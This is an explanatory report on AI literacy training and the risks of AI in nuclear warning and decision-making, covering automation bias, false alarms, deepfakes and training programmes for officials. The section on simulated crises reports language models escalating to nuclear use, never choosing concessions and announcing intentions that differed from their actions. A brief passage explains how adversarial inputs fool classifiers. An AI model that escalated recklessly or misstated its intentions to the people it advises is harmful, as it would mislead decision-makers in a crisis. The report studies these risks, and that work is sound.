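Only an experiment that trains some people and not others can separate the effect of a course from existing differences between people who take it and people who don't. A few researchers have run such experiments, mostly with very short lessons. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) mentions two that worked. Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that people relied less on a program's bad advice after reading a short warning that the program performs worse on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel reported in 2023 that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

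Puppart and Aru randomly assigned 36 Estonian school-leavers to read either a general introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Those who had read the longer text accepted 49 per cent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56 per cent for the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a group of this size. But they also ignored 37 per cent of the correct suggestions, compared with 19 per cent for the others.

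Students who took more time were less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but also more likely to reject right ones. They seem to have become more sceptical without getting better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, although 36 students are too few to be sure.

People who ignore AI advice can make worse decisions, because some of that advice is correct. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a review of how people learn to check AI output, cites an experiment by Shaw and Nave in which correct advice from an AI raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 15. On those figures, the advice improves accuracy overall if it is right more than three times in eight. That threshold would be different if one kind of mistake could start a nuclear war, but a course that taught warning officers to ignore their software would still lead them to disregard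 correct alarms and correct reassurances.

Longer lessons may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop on AI for school pupils. Two days later, the 76 pupils who had attended did better on a science task with a language model than 40 who had not, and they judged its answers more accurately. The result is promising, but it is easier to stay alert during a science task than in a crisis.

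Medicine is closer to nuclear work, because doctors are experts who make serious decisions with incomplete information. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which all the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and were free to consult ChatGPT. Some received its normal suggestions, and others received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the 44 doctors consulted it, and those who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower.

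Twenty hours of training evidently did not make these doctors immune to automation bias. The training may still have helped, but the trial provides little evidence of its effect because the researchers trained every doctor and varied the quality of the advice.

Expertise in the job itself only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

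Doctors, like the Vincennes crew, can have good advice from a machine and gain little from it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those who had the model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

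Changing what people see on the screen may work where training falls short. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors who had already had AI training. Half saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured light based on three other AI models' assessments of its advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than colleagues who saw the advice alone. A nuclear command could use the same approach, though three models trained on similar data might all make the same mistake about an unfamiliar missile.

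Aviation has a longer history with automation, but its best-known lessons come from accidents. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) presents case studies of Tesla's autopilot, incidents at Boeing and Airbus, and military air defence. It concludes that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and that training, design and procedures can all reduce it. Case studies can show how a crew went wrong, but they can't measure how many accidents a particular training course would have prevented.

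### How long the effect lasts

An officer may face a confusing alert months after taking a course on AI. The trials provide little evidence about whether the teaching still helps after that long. Puppart and Aru's students read the text and finished the puzzles in about 24 minutes, and the pupils in the workshop study were tested two days after the workshop.

The nearest evidence comes from teaching people to resist false claims. According to *Verification Learning Theory*, media-literacy lessons and similar exercises help, but the benefit faded within weeks or months in studies that tracked it. The benefit lasted longer for people who had learned rules for judging claims about medical treatments, from school lessons or a podcast, and they still did better a year later. The review also notes that the effects of practice last longer when it is spread over time, and that without a reminder,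 people seldom notice that a new case calls for a rule they already know. A warning officer might remember that software fails on unfamiliar data but not realise that the current data are unfamiliar.

Using AI every day won't necessarily maintain a person's skill at checking its advice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were true. They did much better while an AI was helping them, but their accuracy without it declined. Tiredness within each session may explain some of that decline. Still, it would be unwise to assume that an officer who works with AI every day is getting better at checking it.

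Better software could make automation bias harder to prevent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The ChatGPT of 2024 failed school puzzles that newer models solve easily, and as errors become rarer, people get less practice at catching them.

### A test for nuclear staff

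A military command that wants to know whether a two-day course on AI helps its warning officers could draw lots to decide which crews take the course before a test and which take it afterwards. The second group would spend those two days on other training, so that extra attention alone could not explain a difference in results. It makes sense to assign whole crews rather than individual officers, because people who work together will pass on what they have learned.

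Both groups would then do the same simulator exercises. The protocol for the Pakistani trial, *Trust or Verify?*, is a model for planting errors in AI advice and having reviewers score the answers without knowing who received the errors. A nuclear version would need several kinds of wrong advice. The software might report a launch that had not happened, dismiss one that had, or stay silent when it should have raised an alarm. Most of its advice should be right, and the errors should come after a long accurate run, as in the mammogram study. Officers who met an error every few minutes would soon become suspicious, so the command would learn little about how they behave on an ordinary night shift.

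Training exercises should resemble the real job. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most medical trials have used written cases, while doctors normally gather information as they talk to a patient. Similarly, a page of sensor readings is a poor substitute for a missile attack conference, where people talk over each other, reports conflict and time is short. The exercises must also stay well away from live systems, because the false warning at NORAD in 1979 came from a training tape.

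In some scenarios the officers would record their own judgement before seeing the software's advice. The evaluators could then count how often the advice contradicted an officer's first judgement and what the officer did next, which would avoid the confusion in the West Point figures. But *Verification Learning Theory* notes that judging first is enough by itself to reduce over-reliance. Other scenarios should therefore show the advice straight away, as the real software probably would.

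The command should report two rates separately: how often officers followed wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. If a course cut the first rate by ten percentage points but raised the second by twenty, a single accuracy score could hide or exaggerate the damage, depending on how many errors the evaluators had planted. The command would also have to decide beforehand which mistakes matter most. Believing a false launch report and doubting a true one are different kinds of error, and their relative importance depends on what other checks come later.

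Half of each group could also use a redesigned screen, like the one that helped the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The command would learn whether the course, the screen or both together helped. It might find that a clearer screen helps more than a two-day course and costs less to provide to new officers when others change posts.

Collecting enough decisions is a practical obstacle. A study would need roughly 175 independent decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 18 to 8 per cent in the share of that advice followed, which is about the gap between the public and the cadets. Puppart and Aru had around 70 in each group. Decisions by the same officer tend to be similar, so a command would need even more decisions if each officer made several. Several commands or allied countries might have to pool their results, which secrecy could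 hinder. Using invented sensor data and an unclassified simulator would make pooling easier.

Finally, the same officers should return after about six months, without a refresher, and face new scenarios with a different version of the software. If the trained group has lost its advantage, the command could try short exercises every few weeks instead of one long course. Heads of government are too few for such a trial and unlikely to agree to one, but their advisers could take part, as could former officials who attended meetings during real crises.

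## What people in the nuclear chain need to know about AI

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. Soviet satellites had reported the launch of an American missile, and they soon reported four more. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", Petrov recalled thirty years later in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. His instructions were to go by the computer readouts and pass the warning up the chain of command. Instead, he phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

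Petrov could not see what had set off the alarm, but he had several reasons to doubt it. He had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles, and the screen showed five. Radar operators told him they had registered nothing. The satellite system was fairly new, and according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), he did not completely trust it. Even the clarity of the alert made him suspicious. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure anything could have passed them all in those conditions.

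*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) traces the alarm to sunlight. The sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana had lined up, and high clouds over the base probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep such light out, but that night the angle had the opposite effect. The next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that reflections could not cause false signals in both at once.

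Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, quotes Podvig, whose view of Petrov's role is more modest than the common claim that he saved the world. Petrov was several layers down the chain and could neither approve nor stop a launch. Alerts moved up automatically, false alarms were relatively common, and Soviet leaders would have waited for evidence of nuclear explosions on their own soil. Petrov himself put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, and his reasoning would have failed against an enemy who opened with a small strike. Still, his knowledge of this system and this kind of attack gave him better grounds for doubting the alarm than a general distrust of computers would have.

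### Why most alarms would be false

An officer who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. The answer depends on three numbers. Let p be the chance of an attack in a given period, h the chance that the system detects an attack (the detection rate), and f the chance that it raises an alarm when there is no attack (the false-alarm rate). Then:

chance that an alarm is real = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

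The top of the fraction is the chance that an attack happens and the system detects it, and the bottom is the chance of any alarm, true or false.

Suppose, for illustration, that the period is one day, the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the detection rate is 0.99 and the false-alarm rate is 0.001. Such a system would raise a false alarm only about once every three years. Yet the formula gives a chance of about 1 per cent that an alarm is real.

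In ten million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. On the other days it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of all alarms would be real. Someone who hears that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks may easily assume that an alarm is 99 per cent certain to be real, because they have left out the base rate, which is how common attacks are before anyone sees the evidence.

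Estimating the base rate requires political as well as statistical judgement. If a crisis made an attack a hundred times more likely, at 1 in 1,000, the same alarm would have about a 50 per cent chance of being real. The ability to recognise hot exhaust does not make a program good at judging whether the other side wants a war. The false-alarm rate may also rise in a crisis, since exercises and troop movements produce more signals that are hard to interpret.

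Petrov also considered how many missiles the alarm showed. Suppose that only one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, while false alarms usually show just a few. On the figures above, an alarm showing five missiles would then have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real. An operator who saw only a red light or a single score could not reason this way, because the display would hide the number of missiles.

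### Two sensors and one shared mistake

If a second sensor of the same quality made errors independently of the first, it would confirm 98 of the 99 attacks detected in the ten million days and only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. An alarm from both sensors would therefore have a 91 per cent chance of being real. This is why the United States wants confirmation from two kinds of sensor. However, about two attacks in a hundred would trigger only one sensor or neither.

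Now suppose one AI component processes the data from both sensors, and its faults make both give false alarms at the same time. The extra sensor would confirm all 10,000 false alarms, and the chance that a double alarm is real would stay near 1 per cent. The officer would see two sensors in agreement, just as in the 91 per cent case.

Even a small overlap in the causes of the sensors' false alarms makes a double alarm much less reliable. If one false alarm in a hundred has a shared cause, there would be about 100 shared false alarms and 10 coincidences alongside the 98 real attacks, so a double alarm would have a 47 per cent chance of being real. If one in ten has a shared cause, the chance drops to about 9 per cent. An engineer who says only that two sensors are "mostly independent" has therefore left out the fraction of false alarms they share, which people need to know to judge a double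 alarm.

Two sensors' displays can show the same error because they share software or training examples, or because the same bad input reaches both. Mishra and Reiner note that NORAD used to keep its data in separate systems and that merging the data in Pathfinder helped operators assess threats faster. But the separate systems could also serve as checks on one another, and a merged picture from 300 sensors may contain far fewer than 300 independent pieces of evidence.

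The false warning of 1979 came from a training tape that contained what all the sensors would have shown in a real attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article on the costs and benefits of using AI in nuclear forces, argues that an AI combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack. Recognising the mistake required somebody who could check information outside that data. A warning centre therefore needs at least one source that does not pass through the shared software, even if it is only a telephone line to a radar site.

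### Learning from attacks that never happened

Software can learn what a missile's exhaust looks like from test flights and space launches, but there have been no real nuclear missile attacks for it to learn from. Engineers have to use simulations instead, and the program learns the assumptions behind them. If every simulated attack involves hundreds of missiles, the program may classify a real strike of five as a false alarm, for much the same reason that Petrov dismissed his warning. Mishra and Reiner add that military training data of any kind is scarce compared with what commercial developers can use.

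The same shortage limits testing. A command can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary days, but this takes years. By a common statistical rule, if a system passes n independent trials without an error, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is no higher than about 3/n. To support the false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 used above, the system would have to run for about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, without a false alarm. The detection rate is even harder to establish, because the command can measure it only with missile tests and simulated attacks.

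Even eight quiet years might not include the conditions that cause trouble. The alignment of sun, clouds and satellite in 1983 was rare, and the engineers learned of it from the false alarm. By 2000, Russia had more than 15 years of experience and had built up a record of natural phenomena that Forden and colleagues call enviable. A modern AI system may not keep that advantage for long. If the supplier retrains it every few months, the new version may fail in cases that the old one handled well, and years of test results may no longer apply.

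### What a confidence score measures

AI systems often attach a confidence score to their output, and the Pentagon wants such scores on its new missile-warning alerts. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 90 of every 100 alerts scored at 90 per cent turn out to be real. The "highest" reliability rating that Petrov saw was not calibrated in this way.

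A program can be good at telling attacks from false alarms and still give misleading scores. Engineers often train a program on roughly equal numbers of examples of each, because it would learn little about attacks if they made up only one example in 100,000. The program may then score alarms as if half of all cases were attacks. With the detection and false-alarm rates used earlier, an alarm would score 99.9 per cent, even though the chance of it being a real attack on an ordinary day would be about 1 per cent.

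Engineers can correct the score if they know the true base rate, but nobody knows it for nuclear attack, so any corrected score depends on a guess about how likely an attack is. The score can also mislead when the data are unfamiliar. A program that can label objects only as missiles, aircraft or ordinary clouds has to divide its confidence among those three, and it may give "missile" a high score when the object is none of them.

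A commander who hears "95 per cent" should ask what the figure is a percentage of. A useful answer would describe a set of past cases and include how many of them were like the present one. If the cases were all simulated, the commander should know that before the number influences a missile attack conference.

### Enemies who choose what the software sees

An enemy might deliberately make something look like a missile, which clouds do only by accident. Adversarial robustness is a program's ability to withstand inputs designed to mislead it, and Mishra and Reiner count it among the technical problems that remain difficult. Programs are vulnerable to such inputs because of how they learn. An image classifier relies on whatever features separated its training examples, including some that a person would never notice. An attacker with a similar program can alter an image little by little until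 that program's label for it changes.

In the field, the same trick might use a painted cover that makes software mistake a missile launcher for a lorry, or a cheap decoy that it mistakes for a launcher. Ordinary decoys fool people too, but an AI may fail on something that looks normal to an analyst, and every copy of the program may fail in the same way.

A false-alarm rate measured over years of weather is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate deception, because an enemy will look for the cases in which the software fails. An attacker would want to hide a launch, while a third party hoping to draw two rivals into a war might want to fake one. Adding a different kind of sensor protects against deception only if the same trick cannot fool both.

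### Deepfakes in a crisis

It may be easier to deceive the people in the chain than the sensors. A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with AI to look or sound real. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, warns that American nuclear warning systems are not ready for AI. According to a summary in Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, Dumbacher is concerned about the combination of more automated early warning and more convincing fakes. A false signal and a fake video that seemed to explain it could lead to a fatal mistake.

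The base-rate formula shows how this could happen without anyone tampering with a sensor. A fake speech could persuade a leader that an attack is a hundred times more likely than usual. On the illustrative figures, applying the formula correctly to that false base rate would raise the leader's estimate of the chance that a single alarm is real from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

Published work already offers reported and hypothetical examples of how AI could mislead decision-makers. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes, nuclear weapons* describes an attempt to get information from US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's counterparts by imitating his voice. It also describes India and Pakistan watching each other through "a fog of AI-generated half-truths" during their conflict in May 2025. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Polina Sinovets argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes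 and other disinformation in October 2022, when Moscow's campaign about a "dirty bomb" (an explosive that scatters radioactive material) risked a war between Russia and NATO. An article by Lin in the same collection describes three hypothetical scenarios in which AI shapes leaders' perceptions, contaminates intelligence or disrupts signals between nuclear states.

None of this is evidence of how often a fake would deceive a warning centre, which has better sources than social media. A fake is more likely to reach decision-makers through a leader's phone or an adviser's contacts. Officials can confirm a message by calling back on a line that both sides agreed on beforehand, and they can check whether other evidence fits it. They also have to remember that some messages are real, because a president who has learned to suspect every recording might dismiss a rival's genuine assurance that a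 missile launch was only a test.

### Fluent text that is wrong

A large language model builds an answer by predicting which words are likely to come next. The answer can be equally well written whether it is true or false, so an official can't judge its accuracy by the quality of the writing. The habit of judging this way is hard to drop, because a clear memo from a human analyst often reflects clear thinking.

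The most dangerous errors may be small ones. Suppose a warning log reads "one satellite reports a launch; radar has not confirmed". A language model might shorten this to "satellite and radar data are consistent with a launch", which sounds plausible but wrongly suggests that radar has confirmed the launch. An adviser who reads twenty such summaries in an evening is unlikely to check them all.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system retrieves relevant documents and the model writes from them. Mishra and Reiner list this method as a way to reduce invented content. It also lets the reader check a claim against its source, but this helps only if somebody has time to do so. The article on costs and benefits makes the general point that people can recognise a bad output only if they have something true to test it against. In a nuclear crisis, they may have to check the sensor log or call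 the officer who wrote it.

### A model's best answer and its usual one

Officials usually see AI in a demonstration, which shows what a model did once but not whether it would give the same answer if someone asked again or changed a detail of the question.

Questions of nuclear policy have no agreed right answers, so researchers can measure consistency more easily than accuracy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured the consistency of eight American and Chinese AI models. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis in which a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The researchers varied which country was deciding and how the text described the danger, and gave each model every version five times, with the options in random order.

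In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, the five answers included both a nuclear option (a threat or actual use) and a non-nuclear one. Two advisers who asked the same model the same question could therefore bring opposite suggestions to a meeting. The models ran at a setting that leaves some randomness in their output. A lower setting would probably make the answers more consistent, but it wouldn't make the advice better. Gemini, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

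The content of the prompt affected the models' advice. On average, models picked a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased the rate for three models by four to eight percentage points. A staff officer who writes the prompt can therefore affect the advice without meaning to. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike much less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

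### Language models in simulated crises

In a real crisis, leaders make a series of decisions, and the other side responds to each one. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

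On every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and a random "accident" occasionally pushed a nuclear move one to three steps higher. Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline.

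| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games reaching the tactical nuclear level | Games reaching full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |

*The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves.*

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, but that figure counts every action at or above a certain step, and some of the higher steps are threats of a strategic strike. Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly lower step and the accident rule raised it to full war, although some of Payne's footnotes describe full war as the model's own choice.

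None of the models ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest move they made was to return to the starting position, which they did in about 7 per cent of choices. Only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves, such as threats and strikes, led the other side to de-escalate.

GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it escalated sharply and won most games when there was one. Its earlier restraint had led its opponents to forecast more of the same. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but still forecast a milder move. An adviser who read only the written reasoning might have thought that Gemini had taken the danger into account. GPT-5.2 itself described a plan for several tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled".

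The rules of the game explain some of this behaviour. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that made a concession would usually lose territory and get little in return. The instructions also described one leader as fond of risk and dramatic gestures, so a model that behaved erratically may have been following them. Because the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

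No people played the same games, so the results don't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

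Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, with quite different results. Every model in their study recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Their questions offered no territory to win and ended after one answer. Payne also counts whole games, which could last 40 turns and gave each side many chances to cross a nuclear threshold. Neither study's rates predict what a model would recommend to a real president. A president's staff would ask for several options, argue about them and reject some, while the models in Payne's games made the decisions themselves.

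Simulations are more useful for finding conditions that change a model's behaviour. If a model is restrained in an open-ended exercise but aggressive with a deadline, a safety test without a deadline is not enough for a system that might one day help with a thirty-minute warning. The games can also supply examples for training, such as a confident forecast that proved wrong. They can't show how a leader would respond to a model's advice, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest that the response depends on the person as well as the model. The results apply only to the model versions that Payne and Jensen and colleagues tested, which newer models have replaced.

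### Different jobs, different questions

Trials of AI training have not tested these topics individually on nuclear staff, so the case for teaching them rests mainly on the decisions each person has to make. A warning officer needs the most detail about a particular system. A head of government can leave most of that detail to others, but needs to ask personally whether all the evidence has come through the same software.

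Diplomats have to understand what a promise of human control covers. The article on costs and benefits points out that "the loop" clearly includes the decision to launch, but might not include judging a warning or recommending targets. It also explains why limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles. Satellites can see silos and submarines under construction, but an inspector can't tell what a computer is doing without examining the code it is actually running.

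Legislators face the broadest choice, since they can fund some uses and restrict others. According to the article, uses are less risky when the stakes are low, people have time to review the output, there are clear standards for judging it, and operators can isolate a failure. Software that predicts when a part will wear out meets these criteria far better than software that interprets a missile warning. Some of the systems that matter may be outside the nuclear budget. For example, AI that helped to find submarines could make a first strike more tempting even if it had no connection to NC3.

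| Role | What this person needs to know | Questions to ask about a system |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | An alarm can be probably false even if the system rarely errs. Sensors that agree may share a mistake. Software does not know what the other side intends. | What evidence do we have that did not pass through this software? If the attack were real, what else should we be seeing? What would we lose by waiting? |
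| Adviser | A fluent summary can leave out a doubt. Advice from a language model can change with the wording, the deadline or a repeated question. Voices and videos can be fake. | Did AI help to write this, and who checked it against the sources? Do we get the same answer when we ask again in different words? Who has confirmed this message on another line? |
| Warning officer | How base rates, shared errors and unfamiliar data affect an alarm. What a confidence score does and does not measure. A silent system can also be wrong. | How many past alerts like this one were false? Which sensors use the same software or training data? What has changed since the last update? How would the system behave if someone were trying to deceive it? |
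| Diplomat | Rule-based software, machine learning and language models carry different risks. A promise of human control may leave out warning and planning. Limits on software are hard to verify. | Which functions does this commitment cover? What must the person be able to see and refuse? What could the other side check? Could AI outside the nuclear forces undermine the agreement? |
| Legislator | Test results depend on the data and conditions. A good demonstration is not evidence of consistent performance. No one can test a warning system on real nuclear attacks. | Who tested the system, apart from the supplier? Did the tests include time pressure, deception and the people who will use it? Who must report failures, and to whom? Can operators switch it off and still do their jobs? |

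## Courses for diplomats and nuclear policy officials

Disarmament courses tend to treat AI as one subject among many, and AI courses for diplomats tend to have little to do with nuclear weapons. A diplomat who has to explain what a promise of human control covers could take one of each and still have to work out alone how the two subjects connect. In 2025 and 2026, a few organisers tried to teach them together, mainly in the United States.

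### United Nations teaching in Geneva

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs run a Disarmament Orientation Course for diplomats new to arms control work in Geneva. According to UNIDIR, 47 diplomats and officials from member states and regional organisations attended between 15 and 25 September 2025.

In the first week, the six-module course taught participants where to find UN documents, why women and young people should have more say in disarmament, and how the Conference on Disarmament, the main Geneva negotiating forum, works. That week ended with security in outer space. The second week turned to biological weapons and then to the many agreements on conventional arms. The closing session covered military AI, along with computer network security and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human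 action.

If the six modules were equally long and the last one split its time equally among its three subjects, military AI took up about half a day of the nine working days. UNIDIR's account mentions no module on nuclear weapons or nuclear decisions, though the sessions on the Conference on Disarmament may well have touched on them. Half a day is enough time to tell a newcomer which UN bodies discuss military AI and what they have agreed so far, but not to work through an example of why most alarms from an accurate warning system could be false.

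The organisers aim only to get more diplomats to take part in Geneva's meetings and to build trust among them. That trust may matter more for nuclear risk than the half day on AI. After two weeks together, a diplomat can privately ask a counterpart from another mission what their government means by "human control" before the phrase causes disagreement over a draft.

The Office for Disarmament Affairs also holds dialogues on military AI and produces a podcast about it. Officials can listen to the podcast at any time, but it doesn't test whether they have understood it. In June 2026 the office held informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva. These were discussions rather than a course, though speakers used them to argue about what states should be able to do. One speaker was Irma Argüello, founder of the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, which works on nuclear and other security risks.

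UNIDIR scheduled the launch of its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security for 17 June, the day after Argüello spoke. Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy* (2026) describes a permanent platform that would collect knowledge, keep it available between rounds of talks, and support efforts to help states acquire the skills and institutions to govern a technology, which the UN calls capacity-building. States, companies, universities and civil society groups can take part through a body called the Forum.

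A permanent centre could help with short postings. When a diplomat who understands machine learning leaves Geneva, the replacement would at least know where to ask. However, the centre covers much more than nuclear weapons, and before the launch UNIDIR was still inviting others to support it. Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, joined Switzerland and UNIDIR in hosting the briefing that preceded the launch, which is a hopeful sign for nuclear matters.

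### Using AI at work, or regulating it in weapons

Other institutes also teach diplomats about AI, but their courses cover different subjects. DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains diplomats online, and UNITAR, the UN's training institute, offer courses on using AI at work, for tasks such as research and drafting. The Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, teaches the law that applies to AI, including its military uses. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation approaches the subject through nuclear treaties and inspections.

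Courses on using AI at work deal with nuclear decisions only indirectly, if at all, but they may still be useful to someone who later works on nuclear policy. An official who has seen a language model drop an important "not" from a summary of a trade negotiation has learned that a summary of a warning log could contain the same kind of error. However, a course that only makes people familiar with AI could add to the over-reliance that worried Horowitz and Kahn.

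Legal courses are more useful to a diplomat who has to draft a commitment. They can teach which rules apply when software proposes a target, but a lawyer who knows those rules well may still not know what a confidence score measures.

Nuclear policy courses have many other subjects to cover. IGCC, a University of California institute on global conflict, has run a summer programme for nuclear specialists since 2003. In July 2026 it taught 32 early- and mid-career participants, chosen from nearly 150 applicants. In its account of the year, IGCC mentions the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, faster modernisation of weapons, and a war in the Persian Gulf. Someone planning a nuclear course that summer could reasonably have given these subjects priority over AI.

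### The AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator

The most ambitious attempt to teach nuclear specialists about AI is the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator, which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, announced in February 2026. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded it with a $400,000 grant. IST started the programme because nuclear specialists were debating AI more and more, but few of them had seen first-hand how engineers build, test and deploy it (*IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator*, 2026). Sahil Shah, who leads the programme, wants specialists to base their judgements on how AI systems "actually behave in the real world".

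IST looked for people in mid-career, typically with at least seven to ten years' experience, whose jobs gave them influence over policy in the near future. They would keep those jobs during the programme, which was to run from March to December 2026. It had four parts:

- a five-day stay in the San Francisco Bay Area, with all costs paid, to meet AI researchers and watch them demonstrate and evaluate systems;
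- monthly online seminars on particular links between AI and nuclear weapons;
- small-group projects to produce tools or frameworks that a policy office could use;
- briefings and short papers for decision-makers.

The exercises were to cover early warning, escalation management, verification of agreements and crisis communication. These topics are much closer to nuclear decision-making than anything in the Geneva course. A participant who works on verification, for example, could ask an AI engineer what an inspector would need to see to know which version of a program was running.

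The Institute for Security and Technology chose 26 people from more than 100 applicants for the first cohort of the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator. They are nationals of six countries. The institute's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists their employers.

| Employer | Participants |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon and US armed forces, including four people from the Joint Staff | 8 |
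| US civilian departments: Energy, State and Homeland Security | 6 |
| US nuclear weapons laboratories, a weapons plant and a federally funded research institute | 6 |
| Non-profits, a university and a philanthropy | 4 |
| NATO and the United Nations | 2 |

Several members of the group work very close to nuclear decisions. Some brief senior generals on nuclear options, evaluate the crews of intercontinental missiles, or build decision-support tools for the new generation of American nuclear forces. Others look after the secure lines the State Department uses to exchange messages with foreign governments, advise NATO's secretary general, or design war games about nuclear escalation. One works at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

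IST seems to be relying on advisers, since it can teach the people who write a president's briefings but can't send the president to California for a week. Someone who evaluates missile crews can also pass the lesson on to many others. This approach depends on participants staying in posts where they can use what they learned.

The stay near San Francisco took place in July, and IST staff wrote two reflections on it. *On the Ground in Silicon Valley* (Mishra, 2026) explains how the team designed the week, and *Two Black Boxes* (Murphy, 2026) argues that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to learn each other's subjects. Murphy's conclusion resembles the "translation problem" that participants described at the February 2026 roundtable. However, IST founded the programme on the same belief, so the conclusion is weak evidence of what the 26 participants learned.

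Participants' own views of what they learned would help, but people who enjoyed a free week are likely to praise it. A change in their work would be better evidence. For example, the missile-crew evaluator might add an incorrect AI summary to an exercise, or the State Department might change how it checks that a message on its secure lines is genuine. IST had announced no such change when it introduced the group in April, but it was too early to expect one. The group projects, due to finish by the end of 2026, may provide the first evidence.

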